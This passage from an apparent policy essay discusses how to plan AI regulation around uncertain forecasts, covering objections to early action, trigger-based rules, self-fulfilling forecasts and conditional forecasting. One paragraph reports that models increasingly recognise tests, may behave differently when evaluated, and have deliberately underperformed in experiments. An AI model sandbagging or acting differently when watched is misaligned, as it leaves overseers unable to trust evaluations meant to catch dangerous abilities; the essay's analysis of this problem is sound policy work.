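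*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence. Such rules produce evidence, because companies hold much of the information governments need, including the results of internal tests. This argument works well for disclosure rules, which do relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be small, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to ban something.

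### Objections and replies

An organisation that follows the planning-date rule with k = 4 will be ready too early four times out of five, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Each time will look like a false alarm, and people may stop listening after several of these. The money spent on preparing early could also have gone to present problems. Sarma and colleagues add that premature regulation can favour large companies and discourage research in ways that nobody can measure. They warn that people can justify almost any spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

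Publishing the probability with the warning helps, because nobody should be surprised when an event with a 20% chance doesn't happen. So does choosing measures that keep their value, such as a team that can test any new model. But neither justifies an arbitrarily large k. With k = 19 the plan depends on the 5% date, and forecasts of unlikely events may be especially unreliable. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading forecasters that summer had given it a 5% chance of doing so that year.

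Acting early can also lock in the wrong design. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can set AI on a course that later rules struggle to correct. It recommends treating policies as provisional and building in ways to revise or reverse them from the start. Li and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that lawmakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. However, a rule that is easy to improve is usually also easy to abolish, as the American executive order on AI was.

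Triggers fail if the tests behind them become saturated. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A dangerous model could therefore score too low to set off a trigger.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, secret test sets and several imperfect measures used side by side. A planner can also strengthen safeguards when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This avoids false reassurance from outdated tests, but it will cause more false alarms because tests become outdated quickly.

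Forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talent, which may speed progress up. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A warning can have the opposite effect if it persuades governments to slow AI down, and the forecast would then look wrong because people had acted on it.

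Forecasters can deal with part of this by stating how they assume people will respond. Lifland and colleagues gave a date of 2027 assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a planner has to account for the chance of one. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Planners can also favour measures that don't add to the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying either to win the race or to slow it.

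Conditional forecasts still don't show what a policy would cause. For example, governments might pass a law to slow AI because of a serious accident. Forecasters might then expect more accidents in worlds with the law than without it, even if the law prevents some. Alexander explains that forecasters can reduce this problem by holding more circumstances constant, which takes many more forecasts, but AI systems can produce these easily. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results.
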